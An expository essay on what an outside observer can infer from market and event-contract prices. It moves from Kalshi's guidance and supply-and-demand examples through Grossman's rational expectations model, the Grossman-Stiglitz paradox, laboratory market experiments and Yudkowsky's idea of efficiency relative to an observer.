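# Market prices as an epistemic state: what an outside observer can and cannot read from a price

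## What it means to read a price as a belief

An event contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. When one trades at 60 cents, people commonly conclude that the event is 60% likely and that "the market" thinks so. The second conclusion is about the traders rather than the event, and it treats a crowd of buyers and sellers as if they shared a single opinion.

Exchanges encourage both readings. *Working with Event Contracts*, a customer guide from the US exchange Kalshi, first says that prices "reflect the probabilities that people believe in" and shortly afterwards that they "should reflect the true probabilities". The guide argues that if many people think a price is too high or too low, they can trade on that opinion and expect to gain, so a wrong price should not last. This argument works only if the people who disagree with the price are mostly right. If they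 are mostly wrong, their trading moves the price towards their opinion and away from the true probability.

Official language leans towards the second reading. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice asking for comment on how to regulate these markets, describes contract prices as reflecting participants' "aggregate beliefs". The matter has become more pressing for the Commission because the exchanges it supervises listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and certified about 1,600 in 2025.

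### How a price forms

Every trade needs two people who want opposite sides of it. On Kalshi, one customer pays 60 cents for a YES contract, another pays 40 cents for the matching NO contract, and whoever turns out to be right gets the whole dollar. If both care only about the money they expect to win, the first must think the event is at least 60% likely and the second must think it is at most 60% likely. The price lies between their two estimates and need not match either. Two people who both thought the chance was exactly 60% would expect to gain nothing by trading at 60 cents, so they would have no reason to trade. Kalshi's help page *How are prices calculated?* nevertheless says that if two people believe in a 60% chance, YES will cost 60 cents.

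With many traders, supply and demand determine the price. CORE Econ's *Buying and selling*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, shows how this works for second-hand course books. It ranks the students who want the book by the most they would pay, from 20 dollars for the first to 10 for the twentieth and nothing for the fortieth. It ranks the owners by the least they would accept, from 2.25 dollars for the first to 7 for the twentieth and 12 for the fortieth. At a price of 10 dollars, 32 owners want to sell but only 20 students want to buy, so some owners cut their price. At 7 dollars, there are 26 buyers for 20 books, so the price rises. At 8 dollars, 24 students want to buy and 24 owners want to sell, so nobody has a reason to change the price.

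The 8-dollar price is what the book is worth to the marginal buyer and seller, the last ones who still find a trade worthwhile, rather than an average across everyone who trades. The 24 students who buy would have paid about 14 dollars on average, and the 24 owners who sell would have accepted about 5. If the keenest student had been willing to pay 200 dollars instead of 20, the price would still be 8.

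The price of an event contract is more natural to read as a belief than the price of a textbook, because a winning contract pays everyone the same dollar, while a textbook is worth more to a student who needs it. Before the outcome is known, traders differ mostly in how likely they think the event is. Someone who cares only about average winnings will pay up to 70 cents for a contract on an event they think is 70% likely. But Kalshi's guide mentions that some customers buy contracts to hedge, or offset a loss they would suffer elsewhere. A hotel owner who thinks a hurricane is 50% likely might pay 60 cents for a contract on it as insurance. The extra 10 cents is a risk premium, the part of the price that reflects dislike of risk rather than belief about the outcome.

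A price can settle close to where the supply and demand lines cross even when no trader can see either line. CORE Econ's *Competitive equilibrium and price-taking* describes an experiment in which the economist Vernon Smith gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers a private card each, showing what the good was worth to that person, between 0.75 and 3.25 dollars. The theory predicted six trades at 2 dollars. In the first round there were five trades, all below 2 dollars; by the fifth there were six, most of them very close to 2 dollars. Earlier experiments by Edward Chamberlin, who let students bargain among themselves, had produced lower prices and more trades than the theory predicted. Smith had his subjects call out their offers for all to hear and repeated the game with the same cards, so the result seems to depend on traders being able to watch one another.

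Smith's price of 2 dollars is hard to describe as an opinion, because it followed from all 22 cards together and no one in the room believed it at the start.

### Liquidity and short selling

How much a price can reveal depends on how easily people can trade at it. CFTC's *Futures Glossary* defines a liquid market as one in which people can buy and sell with minimal effect on the price. An illiquid market may hardly have a single price. Suppose a YES contract costs 60 cents and a NO contract costs 45. Somebody is then offering 55 cents for YES, and the 5-cent gap between the two YES prices is the spread. An observer can only place the probability somewhere between 55% and 60%. Kalshi's guide reports that the two costs can add up to as little as 1.01 dollars but sometimes to more than 1.50. At 1.50 dollars, YES might cost 60 cents while the best offer for it is 10 cents, and calling 60% "the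 market's view" would be close to meaningless.

An asking price that no one accepts is even weaker evidence. CORE Econ describes an out-of-print biology text, *The Making of a Fly*, that two sellers offered on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. Their pricing software raised the price to $23.7 million within about a week, before it fell to $106.

People who think a price is too low can buy, but those who think it is too high and do not own the asset need a way to sell it. In the stock market, they can sell short. The Securities and Exchange Commission's investor bulletin *An Introduction to Short Sales* uses the example of a share priced at 60 dollars. The short seller borrows the share and sells it immediately. If the price falls to 40 dollars, the seller buys a share back, returns it to the lender and keeps 20 dollars, less costs. If the price rises to 80 dollars, the seller loses 20 dollars,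 and the possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. The seller also pays interest on the loan and owes the lender any dividends paid on the share. Acting on the same opinion costs less on an event exchange, where someone who thinks 60 cents is too much for YES can buy NO for 40 cents and lose no more than that.

### Why a predictable change is a chance of profit

The expectation of a quantity is its average over everything that might happen, with each possibility counted in proportion to its probability. A conditional expectation is the same average worked out in the light of particular information. Take a contract on a candidate's victory that trades at 60 cents the day before a poll comes out. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a good poll, which would lift the price to 64 cents, and a 25% chance of a bad one, which would drop it to 48. The expected price tomorrow is

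0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 48 = 60 cents.

The price will probably go up, but buying today earns nothing on average, because the fall, though less likely, would be larger than the rise. A trader who has seen some of the poll's early returns might put the chance of a good result at 90%. Given that information, the expected price is 0.90 × 64 + 0.10 × 48 = 62.4 cents, so the trader expects to make 2.4 cents per contract by buying now and selling tomorrow.

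Buying closes the gap because each purchase uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price, until at about 62.4 cents the trader has no reason to continue. A trader who expected the price to fall on average would sell short, or buy NO, and push it down. In a liquid market, then, anyone with money who can predict a price change on average has a chance to profit, and trading on the prediction removes the change. Samuelson (2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, first published in 1965, put this argument in mathematical form. He deduced from a fairly general model that the next price change is uncorrelated with the previous one and that the expected gain from holding the asset is zero, then extended the result to allow a steady average rate of return.

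The argument depends on both buying and selling being cheap. With a 5-cent spread, trading on the 2.4 cents in the example would lose money, so the predictable rise would remain. Selling can also be harder than buying. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* describes the New York Stock Exchange rules of its day, under which the lender of a share kept the proceeds of the short sale and paid no interest on them. A short seller could therefore profit only if the share's total return, including dividends, was below zero. If everyone expected one share to return 2% a year and comparable shares 8%, the first would be overpriced, but shorting it would still lose money.

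### Calibration

Past outcomes can help show whether a price should be trusted as a probability. A set of prices is calibrated if events happen as often as the prices imply. For example, of 200 contracts that traded at 60 cents, about 120 should have paid out. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), a statistical study of trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, starts with the US presidential election contracts that traded near 62 cents on the evening of 5 November 2024. Le writes that reading those prices as a 62% chance is "natural but not automatic", since it is correct only if contracts at that price pay out about 62% of the time. One election cannot show whether they do.

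Calibration means that the expected payoff, given only the price, equals the price. This property is useful but modest. About 38% of the resolved Kalshi contracts in Le's data ended in YES, so an exchange that priced every one of them at 38 cents would have been well calibrated across the whole set, but its prices would not have helped anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Calibration also depends on which prices one pools. For Kalshi contracts at 75 cents, Le estimates that the event happened about 89% of the time in politics and about 69% in weather. Someone who knows both the price and the topic can therefore have a conditional expectation that differs from the price. For this reason, one later position defines efficiency relative to what a particular observer knows.

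### One number and two questions

An epistemic state is whatever determines a system's current estimates and how it will revise them. The way it revises them matters as much as the estimates themselves.

Two friends each say that a bent coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. One has watched it land heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, and the other has seen 3 heads in 5. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. If each estimates the chance from the share of heads seen so far, the first friend moves to 610 out of 1,010, still about 60%, and the second to 13 out of 15, about 87%.

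People who assign the same probability to an outcome can also update in opposite directions on the same evidence. Suppose two voters both give a candidate a 60% chance of winning, which is odds of 3 to 2, and both then learn that turnout is high. One thinks high turnout is twice as likely if the candidate is winning, so she doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The other thinks it is twice as likely if the candidate is losing, so he halves the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The original 60% could not have shown which voter was which, because a single probability does not fully describe what a person believes.

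Reading a market price as a belief raises two questions for an outside observer who sees the prices but not the traders' beliefs, holdings or plans. The first is whether the observer is justified in adopting the price as their own estimate. The second is whether the observer can tell from the price how the market will respond to news or to an offer to trade. The AI researchers Nate Soares and John Wentworth posed the problem in this form in an exchange that Soares wrote up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

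Two prices can deserve equal trust and still differ in how far an order would move them. Imagine two contracts at 60 cents, on exchanges with equally good records of calibration, so that an observer has equal reason to adopt either price. Someone then places an order to buy 10,000 contracts on each exchange. On one, thousands of sellers are waiting just above 60 cents, and the price rises to 61 cents; on the other there are few, and it rises to 75. Exchanges display some of the waiting orders, but not always all of them. The CFTC glossary describes electronic orders that show other participants only a portion at first, and more as the visible part trades. Exchanges also don't show what a trader would do after tomorrow's news.

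A parlay is a single bet that pays only if several outcomes all happen. If contracts on three unrelated games trade at 60 cents each, a parlay on all three should be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 cents. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi's parlays across different games cost systematically more than this multiplication implies, and that the excess grows with the number of games. An observer who knows this can predict a good deal about the price of a five-game parlay but has good reason not to adopt that price as a probability.

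People have taken five positions on what an outside observer can learn from a price. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that prices summarise knowledge scattered among many people. On a second view, it is enough that the observer cannot predict a price's average error. A third takes the price to be a weighted sum of traders' beliefs. Wentworth argues that a market can have efficient prices while its behaviour depends on holdings that outsiders cannot see, and Soares replies that able traders would find ways to remove that dependence. The disagreements are over whether outsiders can predict the errors in prices, whether hidden holdings change how real markets behave, and whether a price stays informative once someone acts on it.

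## The view that prices summarise what traders know

The most optimistic of the five positions holds that a price condenses what many people separately know, so that someone who sees only the price can do about as well as someone who had gathered all their knowledge. Hayek (1945) argued for this position in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, as part of a case against central economic planning. He allowed that a planner might collect scientific knowledge by appointing the right experts, but much useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half-empty, and somebody in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle. This knowledge changes from day to day, and statistics lose it because they lump together things whose differences may matter for a decision. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, but they then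 need some way to take account of what is happening elsewhere.

His example is tin. If a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply is lost, the price rises and people who use tin start to economise on it. A few people know directly about the new demand and divert tin to meet it. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin and then to the substitutes for those, and hardly anyone involved knows what started it. Hayek thought it "very significant" that it does not matter which of the two causes raised the price. In his view, the market reaches the solution that "one single mind possessing all the information" might have reached. He added that the adjustments are probably never perfect, and that the system works less well when prices are slow to move.

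The argument is about people who use tin. They need to know only how scarce tin has become, and the price they have to pay reflects that. An outside observer who wants to forecast next year's price also needs to know why tin has become scarce. If a mine has flooded, the price may drop when the mine reopens; if a new industry has started buying tin, it may stay high. According to *Information and Market Equilibrium*, a theoretical paper from 1975, uninformed observers can deduce inside information from a price change when each price corresponds to exactly one version of the useful part of that information. This condition plausibly holds for a manufacturer, for whom the useful part is the scarcity. It can fail for a forecaster, who also needs the cause, because a flooded mine and a new industry can produce the same price.

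The economist Scott Sumner holds a strong present-day version of the view. Writing on Econlib in 2019, he called the beliefs revealed in market prices the most useful types of truth. He imagined an event contract, on sale in 2008, on whether physicists would announce the discovery of the Higgs boson within ten years, as they did in 2012. Sumner would trust its price more than the average estimate of either the public or everyone with a doctorate in physics. He thinks the price would reflect what the physicists believed, with the right weight given to each of them, though he does not think traders are cleverer than physicists. Over hundreds of such questions, he expected markets to do slightly better than experts, but he offered this as a belief and reported no test of it.

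One of his readers, Jonathan Seed, replied that if there were a market in the future size of the economy, he would immediately sell short to hedge his shares against a recession, and that many others would probably do the same. Observers could correct for such hedging if the resulting risk premium were constant, but Seed saw very little evidence that risk premiums are constant.

### How a price can contain every trader's information

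In 1976 the economist Sanford Grossman showed how a price in one kind of market comes to give each person's knowledge the right weight, something neither Hayek nor Sumner shows. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quotes his conclusion that "the equilibrium price summarizes all the information in the market". Liu (2024) sets out the derivation in *Grossman (1976) Notes*.

Traders can hold cash, which earns no interest in this simplified version, or shares that will pay an uncertain amount at the end. They start with a common prior, meaning that they all attach the same probabilities to the possible payoffs before anyone learns anything. Each trader then receives a private signal, which is the true payoff plus some random error. The errors are independent of one another. Payoffs and errors both follow the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. The traders dislike risk, and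 each one wants to hold

(expected payoff − price) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of the payoff)

shares, where the variance measures how uncertain the payoff still is to that trader.

Suppose there are three traders and three shares. The prior has a mean of 100 dollars and a variance of 400, the error in each signal has a variance of 300, and each trader's risk aversion is 0.05. The signals are 90, 100 and 125, with a mean of 105.

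At first, each trader uses only their own signal, so their best estimate lies 400 ÷ (400 + 300), or four-sevenths, of the way from the prior mean to the signal. The three estimates are about 94.3, 100 and 114.3 dollars, each with a remaining variance of about 171. The traders want a total of three shares when the price is 94.3 dollars, with the most pessimistic trader wanting none, the middle one two-thirds of a share, and the most optimistic two and a third.

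But traders who know how the others behave can also learn from the price. The price of 94.3 dollars depended on the three signals only through their mean, so these traders can work backwards from it to that mean, 105. The mean of three equally precise signals is a better guide than any one of them, because its error has a variance of 100 instead of 300. The best estimate is now 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or four-fifths, of the way from 100 to 105, so all three traders arrive at 104 dollars, with a remaining variance of 80. At 94.3 dollars, each of them now wants about 2.4 shares, including the pessimist, who previously wanted none.

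With only three shares available, the price has to rise. At 100 dollars, each trader wants (104 − 100) ÷ (0.05 × 80) = 1 share, and the market clears. Economists call this a rational expectations equilibrium, because the traders' beliefs already allow for what the price reveals. Grossman's general formula for it is

price = (1 − w) × prior mean + w × mean signal − remaining variance × number of shares ÷ total risk tolerance.

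Here w is the four-fifths, and each trader's risk tolerance is 1 divided by their risk aversion. The three traders' risk tolerances add up to 60. With these numbers, the price is 20 + 84 − 4 = 100 dollars.

The price is a sufficient statistic for the signals, so anyone who knows the formula and sees the price would learn nothing more about the payoff by also seeing the signals. If the trader who received 90 announced it to the others, no one would change their estimate. The price does not show how far apart the signals were, since three signals of 105 would also have produced a price of 100 dollars, but in this model the spread has no bearing on the payoff.

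The last term in the formula is the risk discount, a risk premium that lowers the price. Given everything the traders know, their estimate is 104 dollars, but they pay 100 because the shares are risky. An outside observer has to know the discount to work out the estimate from the price. If the traders were twice as risk-averse, the discount would be 8 dollars, and a price of 100 would imply an estimate of 108.

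Price changes are just as easy to misread. Before the signals arrived, the estimate was 100 and the remaining variance 400, so the discount was 20 dollars and the price was 80. The signals raised the price by 20 dollars, but only 4 dollars of that came from better news about the payoff, and the other 16 came from the drop in traders' uncertainty.

If each trader already held one share at 80 dollars, nobody needed to trade for the price to reach 100. *Information, trade and common knowledge* proves more generally that when markets are open both before and after traders receive private information, there is always an equilibrium in which no trade takes place but the change in relative prices is a sufficient statistic for everything the traders have learned. Low trading volume therefore does not prove that a price does not reflect news.

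In Grossman's model, an observer who knows the formula can add the discount back to the price, adopt the result of 104 dollars as an estimate, and predict how the market will respond to news. For example, if someone publishes a fourth signal of 123, as precise as the others, the estimate rises to 108 dollars, the discount shrinks to about 3.2, and the price moves to about 104.8. This is the best case for treating a price as an epistemic state, but it requires the observer to know the prior, the precision of the signals, the number of shares and the traders' risk tolerance, none of which can be read from the price.

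According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2004), proofs like Grossman's also assume that traders share a prior, receive private signals of a specified form, update by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities), revise again when they see the price, and all know that the market has this structure. Manski's own analysis of event contracts drops the common prior. Without one, a trader who sees a high price cannot tell whether other traders have received good news or were optimistic to begin with.

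### Why anyone would pay for information

Signals are free in the model, but real traders have to spend time or money on research. Suppose each signal costs 1 dollar. In the example, the trader who received 125 ended up with one share at 100 dollars, like the other two. Someone who bought no signal could have looked at the price, done the same, and been a dollar better off.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), built a general argument on this problem. If some traders pay for information and the price reveals all of it, each of them would do better to stop paying. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and somebody can gain by buying information as long as it is cheap enough. No number of informed traders is stable, so a competitive market in which prices reflect all costly information cannot exist. Hu and Qin (2006) found that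 the difficulty is even greater in Grossman's 1976 model. In that model the price reveals everything traders have learned, but their expected welfare falls as more of them become informed. Nobody therefore has a reason to buy a signal, even when no one else has one, and the market settles with all traders uninformed.

Grossman and Stiglitz resolved the paradox by adding noise. In their model, the return on a share has one part that a trader can learn by paying a fixed cost and another that nobody can learn. The number of shares for sale also varies at random, and uninformed traders cannot see it. When the price is high, they cannot tell whether informed traders have had good news or few shares are for sale. Uninformed traders learn something from the price, but informed traders keep an advantage because, on average, they buy underpriced shares and sell overpriced ones. Traders keep buying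 information until this advantage is worth only what the information costs.

The model gives an exact figure for how much stays hidden. As long as some traders but not all of them are informed, the share of the variation in the learnable part that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n,

where a is risk aversion, c is the cost of the information, e is about 2.718, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. If risk aversion is 0.05 and the two parts vary equally, the price leaves about 11% of the variation hidden when information costs 1 dollar and about 65% when it costs 5.

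The amount of noise does not appear in this formula, which Grossman and Stiglitz found remarkable. More noise makes the price harder to read, but it also makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it. In the model, these two effects cancel exactly. The cancellation depends on the model's particular assumptions about risk and probability, but it still gives an observer a reason to consider how much it costs to learn the relevant facts, as well as how many people seem to be trading for reasons unrelated to information.

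When information is cheap and nearly everyone is informed, traders hold almost the same beliefs and have little reason to trade with one another. Grossman and Stiglitz therefore expected very little trading in markets whose prices reveal a great deal. Prices in such markets may contain a lot of information, but bid-ask spreads are often wide.

The uninformed traders in this model are in much the same position as Hayek's tin users, who see a higher price without knowing whether demand has risen or supply has fallen. The tin users can act correctly without knowing the cause, but the traders can't, because good news implies a great deal about what a share will eventually pay, while a shortage of shares on sale today implies nothing. Hayek's argument therefore gives stronger support for using the price to decide how much tin to use than for using it to predict tin's future price. Grossman and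 Stiglitz did not reject his view of what prices are for. They cited him for the point that price systems matter only when information is costly, and prices cannot fully reflect costly information.

They also thought adding contracts would make the problem worse, because each new contract has its own price and uninformed traders can compare prices to separate news from noise. In a complete market, where people can buy a contract on every outcome they care about, the prices would reveal everything and nobody would pay for research.

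### Evidence from laboratory markets

It is hard to test in an ordinary market whether a price contains everything traders know, because nobody can list everything those traders know. An experimenter can give traders the information and then check whether the price reflects it. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, did this with students in the United States and India. In each round, one of three outcomes, X, Y or Z, determined what a security would pay. If the outcome was X, half of the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z. No trader knew the outcome, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together. They could not talk to each other and could only call out offers to buy and sell.

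In one market, twelve traders dealt in a security that was equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490 francs (the experiment's currency) to whoever held it. Suppose the true value was 50. Traders who knew it was not 240 would expect it to be worth 270 francs on average, and those who knew it was not 490 would expect 145. If traders used only their own clues, the first group would bid the price up to 270. The price can fall to 50 only if traders also reason about each other. Someone who knew the value was not 50 would pay up to 365, so if nobody bids above 270, there is probably no such person, in which case the value must be 50.

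The traders did not manage this at first. Plott and Sunder report that in the first round the security was worth 490 francs but sold for 291 on average. In the last three rounds it was worth 490, 240 and 50 francs, and the average prices were 449, 240 and 84. If traders had used only their own clues, the prices should have been 365, 365 and 270. In a longer market with the same three values and a different group, the final prices were within about a franc of the security's true value.

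The results changed when the same security paid different amounts to different people, to represent differences in what people want or need. Of eight such markets, only one had prices that were predicted better by a model in which traders know everything than by a model in which they use only their own clues. In some of these markets, the price settled at a similar level whatever the outcome was. Plott and Sunder suspected that traders could not tell whether a high bid came from someone with good news or from someone to whom the security paid more. An observer who does not know the traders' risk tolerance has the same trouble interpreting Grossman's price.

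The problem largely disappeared when the experimenters replaced the single security with three contracts, each of which paid only if its own outcome occurred, even though traders still received different payments. One group traded the three contracts for nine rounds and then a single security for four. Prices were on average 13 francs away from what fully informed traders would have paid by the end of the first stage, and 67 francs away by the end of the second. The group had less time to get used to the second arrangement, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that event contracts are a better source of information, because a bid for a contract on X mostly shows that the bidder thinks X is likely. The three contracts did not lead to the collapse that Grossman and Stiglitz predicted, but the experimenters gave out the clues free, so nobody had to decide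 whether to pay for one.

These successes have not held up well. In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) repeated the five markets that had worked, running each four times with 144 students at Chapman University in California. They registered their plan in advance and used the original sequence of outcomes. In the seventh round of one market with three contracts, the outcome was X, so the X contract was worth as much as 230 francs and the Y contract nothing. Plott and Sunder's traders had paid an average of 215 francs for X and 1 franc for Y, while the Chapman students paid 98 for X and 67 for Y.

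Across all the sessions, the assumption that traders pool their information did not predict prices better than both of two simpler assumptions. Its average error was larger than that of the assumption that each trader relies on his or her own clue. In the new markets with three contracts, the contracts tended to end up with the people the pooling theory predicted would hold them, more so than the private-clue theory could explain. But an observer who took the prices in that seventh round as a summary of what the traders knew would have given Y a substantial chance, even though the traders' clues together ruled it out.

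The replication had four times as much data as the original and a plan fixed beforehand, so it deserves more weight as evidence of how reliably these particular markets work. It does not show that prices never pool information. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, the same researchers found robust evidence of pooling in another design that combined features of the original markets. They concluded that pooling is fragile and that people should expect it only in limited circumstances.

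## The view that a price need only be efficient relative to you

In Grossman's model, an observer could turn a price into an estimate only by knowing how the price had formed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, thinks an observer can ignore how a price formed and ask only whether they can predict its error. An observer who cannot say whether the price is too high or too low on average has no better estimate.

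His main illustration is about a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, rather than a market. Suppose someone asks it how many hydrogen atoms there are in the Sun. Its answer will not be exactly right, because nobody can measure the Sun's mass that precisely. But it would be odd to expect the answer to be 10% too low on the grounds that hydrogen atoms are light and the AI may have overlooked this. An AI that capable would also know this and would already have corrected for it. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the general definition that an agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates.

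One reader of the article turned the argument into a short proof. It assumes that the AI corrects any bias it knows about and predicts its own errors better than humans do. If a human could predict one of the AI's errors, the AI could too, and would already have corrected it. A market relies on traders, rather than a single mind, to correct biases by buying what seems underpriced and selling what seems overpriced. The argument therefore applies to markets only if the people who see an error can profit from correcting it. Much of Yudkowsky's account is about cases where they can't.

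### What the observer has to take into account

Let v be what a contract eventually pays, p its price, and I everything else the observer knows. The price is efficient relative to that observer if

E[v | p, I] = p.

A price is efficient relative to an observer if it equals the payoff they expect, given the price and everything else they know. Calibration is a weaker condition because it takes only the price into account, so a set of prices can be calibrated overall and still fail this test for someone who also knows each contract's topic.

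The observer has to take the price itself into account, because it may contain information that he or she lacks. Suppose Ann has read about a court case and thinks the plaintiff has a 45% chance of winning, then sees that a contract on the plaintiff's victory costs 60 cents. If the test left out the price, she would have to call the contract 15 cents too expensive, and almost any price that reflected facts unknown to her would fail in the same way. The test should instead use what she believes after considering why the price is 60 cents. If she knows that lawyers who sat through the hearings are trading heavily, she may decide that 60% is a better estimate than her own, in which case the price is efficient relative to her. If she knows that most of the traders are fans of the plaintiff, she may settle on 50%, and the price is then 10 cents too high relative to her.

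An overconfident observer will think he can predict errors in many prices. Yudkowsky imagines an Uncle Albert who believes that he tripled his money through his skill in picking one internet share. Arbital's definition refers to a "real error" that the observer can systematically predict, so that Albert's confidence alone doesn't make the market inefficient relative to him. The observer's information must therefore support the expectation in the formula, and only a record over many prices can show that it does. Even a good record may mislead, because someone who sells options, and so promises to pay out if a price moves sharply, can earn small sums for years and then lose everything in one crash.

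The same price can be efficient relative to one person and inefficient relative to another. Suppose contracts on 100 proposed mergers each trade at 30 cents, and 30 of the mergers go ahead. A layperson who cannot tell the 100 cases apart can do no better than estimate 30% for each. An insider knows which 25 mergers the boards have privately agreed to. Of those 25, 24 go ahead, compared with 6 of the other 75. The insider's estimates are therefore 96% and 8%, so all 100 prices are inefficient relative to the insider.

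If a price is efficient relative to an insider, it is also efficient relative to a layperson who sees the price, knows only part of what the insider knows, and started from the same probabilities. The layperson's expectation is an average of the expectations the insider might have, and if each of those equals the price, so does their average. But a price can be efficient relative to the layperson without being efficient relative to the insider. Yudkowsky can therefore hold that the stock market is efficient relative to him and nearly all his readers, while allowing that the best hedge fund managers, company insiders or a superintelligence might predict its errors.

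### Errors and price movements

Yudkowsky describes efficiency in two ways that are easy to confuse. Arbital's definition is about the error in an estimate, the gap between the estimate and the truth. Elsewhere he calls a market efficient if you cannot predict its average price movement. For a two-year horizon, he compares today's price with the price at which supply and demand will balance in two years, and that later price may also be wrong.

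For an event contract held until it settles, predicting the price's average error is equivalent to predicting its average movement, ignoring interest and any risk premium, because the price ends at 1 dollar or zero depending on what happened. Yudkowsky mentions a magazine article that mocked a political prediction market because its price moved whenever a new poll came out. If the polls contained news, the price should have moved. The criticism would have been valid only if the writer could have predicted the average movement before the polls appeared.

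A share has no settlement date. Its price next year depends on what buyers will pay then, so its movements may be unpredictable even if the price is far from what the company's future dividends are worth. Conversely, some movements are predictable even though the price is not wrong. If a share costs 100 dollars the day before it pays a 2-dollar dividend, it will tend to open the next day at about 98, because new buyers no longer receive the dividend. A house has no settlement date either, and whether it is worth its price to someone who will live in it is a different question from whether it is worth that price to someone who plans to sell it in two years.

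On either description, efficiency is a claim only about averages, so the price of a share that may rise or fall sharply tomorrow can be as efficient as one that never moves. An observer who finds a price efficient can adopt it as an estimate, but learns almost nothing about how far tomorrow's news will move it. Yudkowsky does not claim that a market with efficient prices also produces good choices between courses of action, which would be a separate property.

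### Errors that people can see but not profit from

If nobody can profit from correcting an error, it may stay in the price even when many people see it. Yudkowsky's example is Color Labs, a startup with an app for sharing photographs with people nearby. It raised $41 million, including $20 million from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He recalls that nearly everyone discussing it on the forum Hacker News expected it to fail, as he did. It did fail, and its team of 20 went to Apple for $7 million. The critics could not have made money from their prediction, because nobody could sell the startup's shares short. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable, meaning that observers cannot profit from a mispricing even if they can see it. The example shows how an error can persist, but it is weak evidence that the forum's readers could predict such errors, since that depends on how often they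 also dismissed startups that went on to succeed.

His imaginary town of Boomville shows what this does to prices. About 10,000 of its 100,000 houses come up for sale in a year. Twenty thousand would-be buyers believe that house prices can only rise, while 10,000 hedge fund managers think the local shale-oil business may collapse and bring down house prices. If houses were like shares, the managers could borrow some, sell them to the optimists and push the price down. But nobody can borrow the house at 6702 West Street, sell it and later return an identical one. The optimists bid against one another until half of them give up, and the other 10,000 buy the houses. The managers can refuse to buy, but that doesn't lower the optimists' bids.

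An obviously underpriced house would sell quickly, because any of many investors could buy it. Boomville may therefore have many overpriced houses but few underpriced ones. Yudkowsky traces the idea that efficiency requires short selling to the economist Edward Miller in 1977. An outside observer who knows nothing about shale oil can still use this idea. Where people can buy freely but cannot sell short, a price is more likely to be too high than too low, and the observer should allow for this before adopting the price.

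Knowing that a price is wrong can be useful even when there is no way to bet against it. A homeowner in Boomville can sell, and someone who was about to buy a house there can rent instead. Yudkowsky concludes that house buyers should judge for themselves whether a price is sensible, even if they are not experts, whereas they would gain little by doing the same for a heavily traded share.

Fees and limits can have the same effect as a ban on short selling. At one point during the 2016 presidential election, a contract on Hillary Clinton's victory cost 60 cents on PredictIt, which was open to US citizens, and 80 cents on Betfair, a larger international exchange that was not. Donald Trump's contract cost 20 cents on Betfair. Anyone able to trade on both could have bought Clinton for 60 cents and Trump for 20, and received a dollar whichever won, a return of 25% before costs. The Clinton contract's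 expected payoff could not be both 60 and 80 cents, so at least one price was inefficient relative to everyone who had seen both.

Yudkowsky looked into buying Clinton contracts on PredictIt. The site took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and capped spending on any one contract at $850. He would have owed 28% federal and 9.3% state income tax on any gains. Suppose Betfair's 80% was right. At 60 cents each, $850 would have bought about 1,417 contracts, with an expected profit of about $283 before fees and taxes. If he paid tax on his profit after the 10% fee and could not deduct a loss, fees and taxes would have reduced this to about $31, which fits his own estimate of not much more than $30. On the same assumptions, a buyer who was sure Clinton's chance was 80% would have stopped buying at about 63 cents. An observer who saw only PredictIt's price should therefore have allowed for a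 wide range of probabilities around it.

### Bad decisions and efficient prices

Yudkowsky uses a third term, adequate, for a system that takes its cheap opportunities to produce something people want. He imagines academics who take on any project that yields at least two citations per day of work, and funders who support any project that brings enough prestige. A project that would save many lives at little cost but bring neither citations nor prestige will not happen. A researcher willing to give up citations would find no funder, and a funder willing to give up prestige would find no qualified researcher. The system is inadequate at saving lives but still difficult to exploit, because everyone in it is already competing hard for citations, money and prestige.

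People may misread prices if they confuse efficiency with adequacy, which is not a property of prices. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whose mistakes many traders had recognised for years. Arbital uses this to argue that companies make predictable errors in how they are run. The jump does not mean that the earlier price was wrong. Traders could not remove the executive, so a sensible price took the continuing mistakes into account and rose when they were about to end. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Bank of Japan. He thought he understood monetary policy better than the bank did, and Japanese asset prices rose sharply as soon as people learned that the bank would create more money. Traders had apparently understood the matter too, so he could not have got rich from knowing it.

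### Fama's information sets

Economists treated efficiency as relative long before Yudkowsky wrote about it. In a 1970 review of the evidence, Eugene Fama called a market efficient with respect to a set of information if its prices "fully reflect" that information. In his weak form of efficiency, the set contains only past prices. The semi-strong form adds everything publicly available, and the strong form includes facts only some people know. Fama thought the evidence supported the weak and semi-strong forms well. He accepted exceptions to the strong form, such as company officers who profited from what they knew about their own firms. These officers are in the same position as the insider in the merger example.

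Fama's condition also allows for the return that investors require for waiting and for bearing risk. Leaving dividends aside, it can be written as

expected next price = price × (1 + required return).

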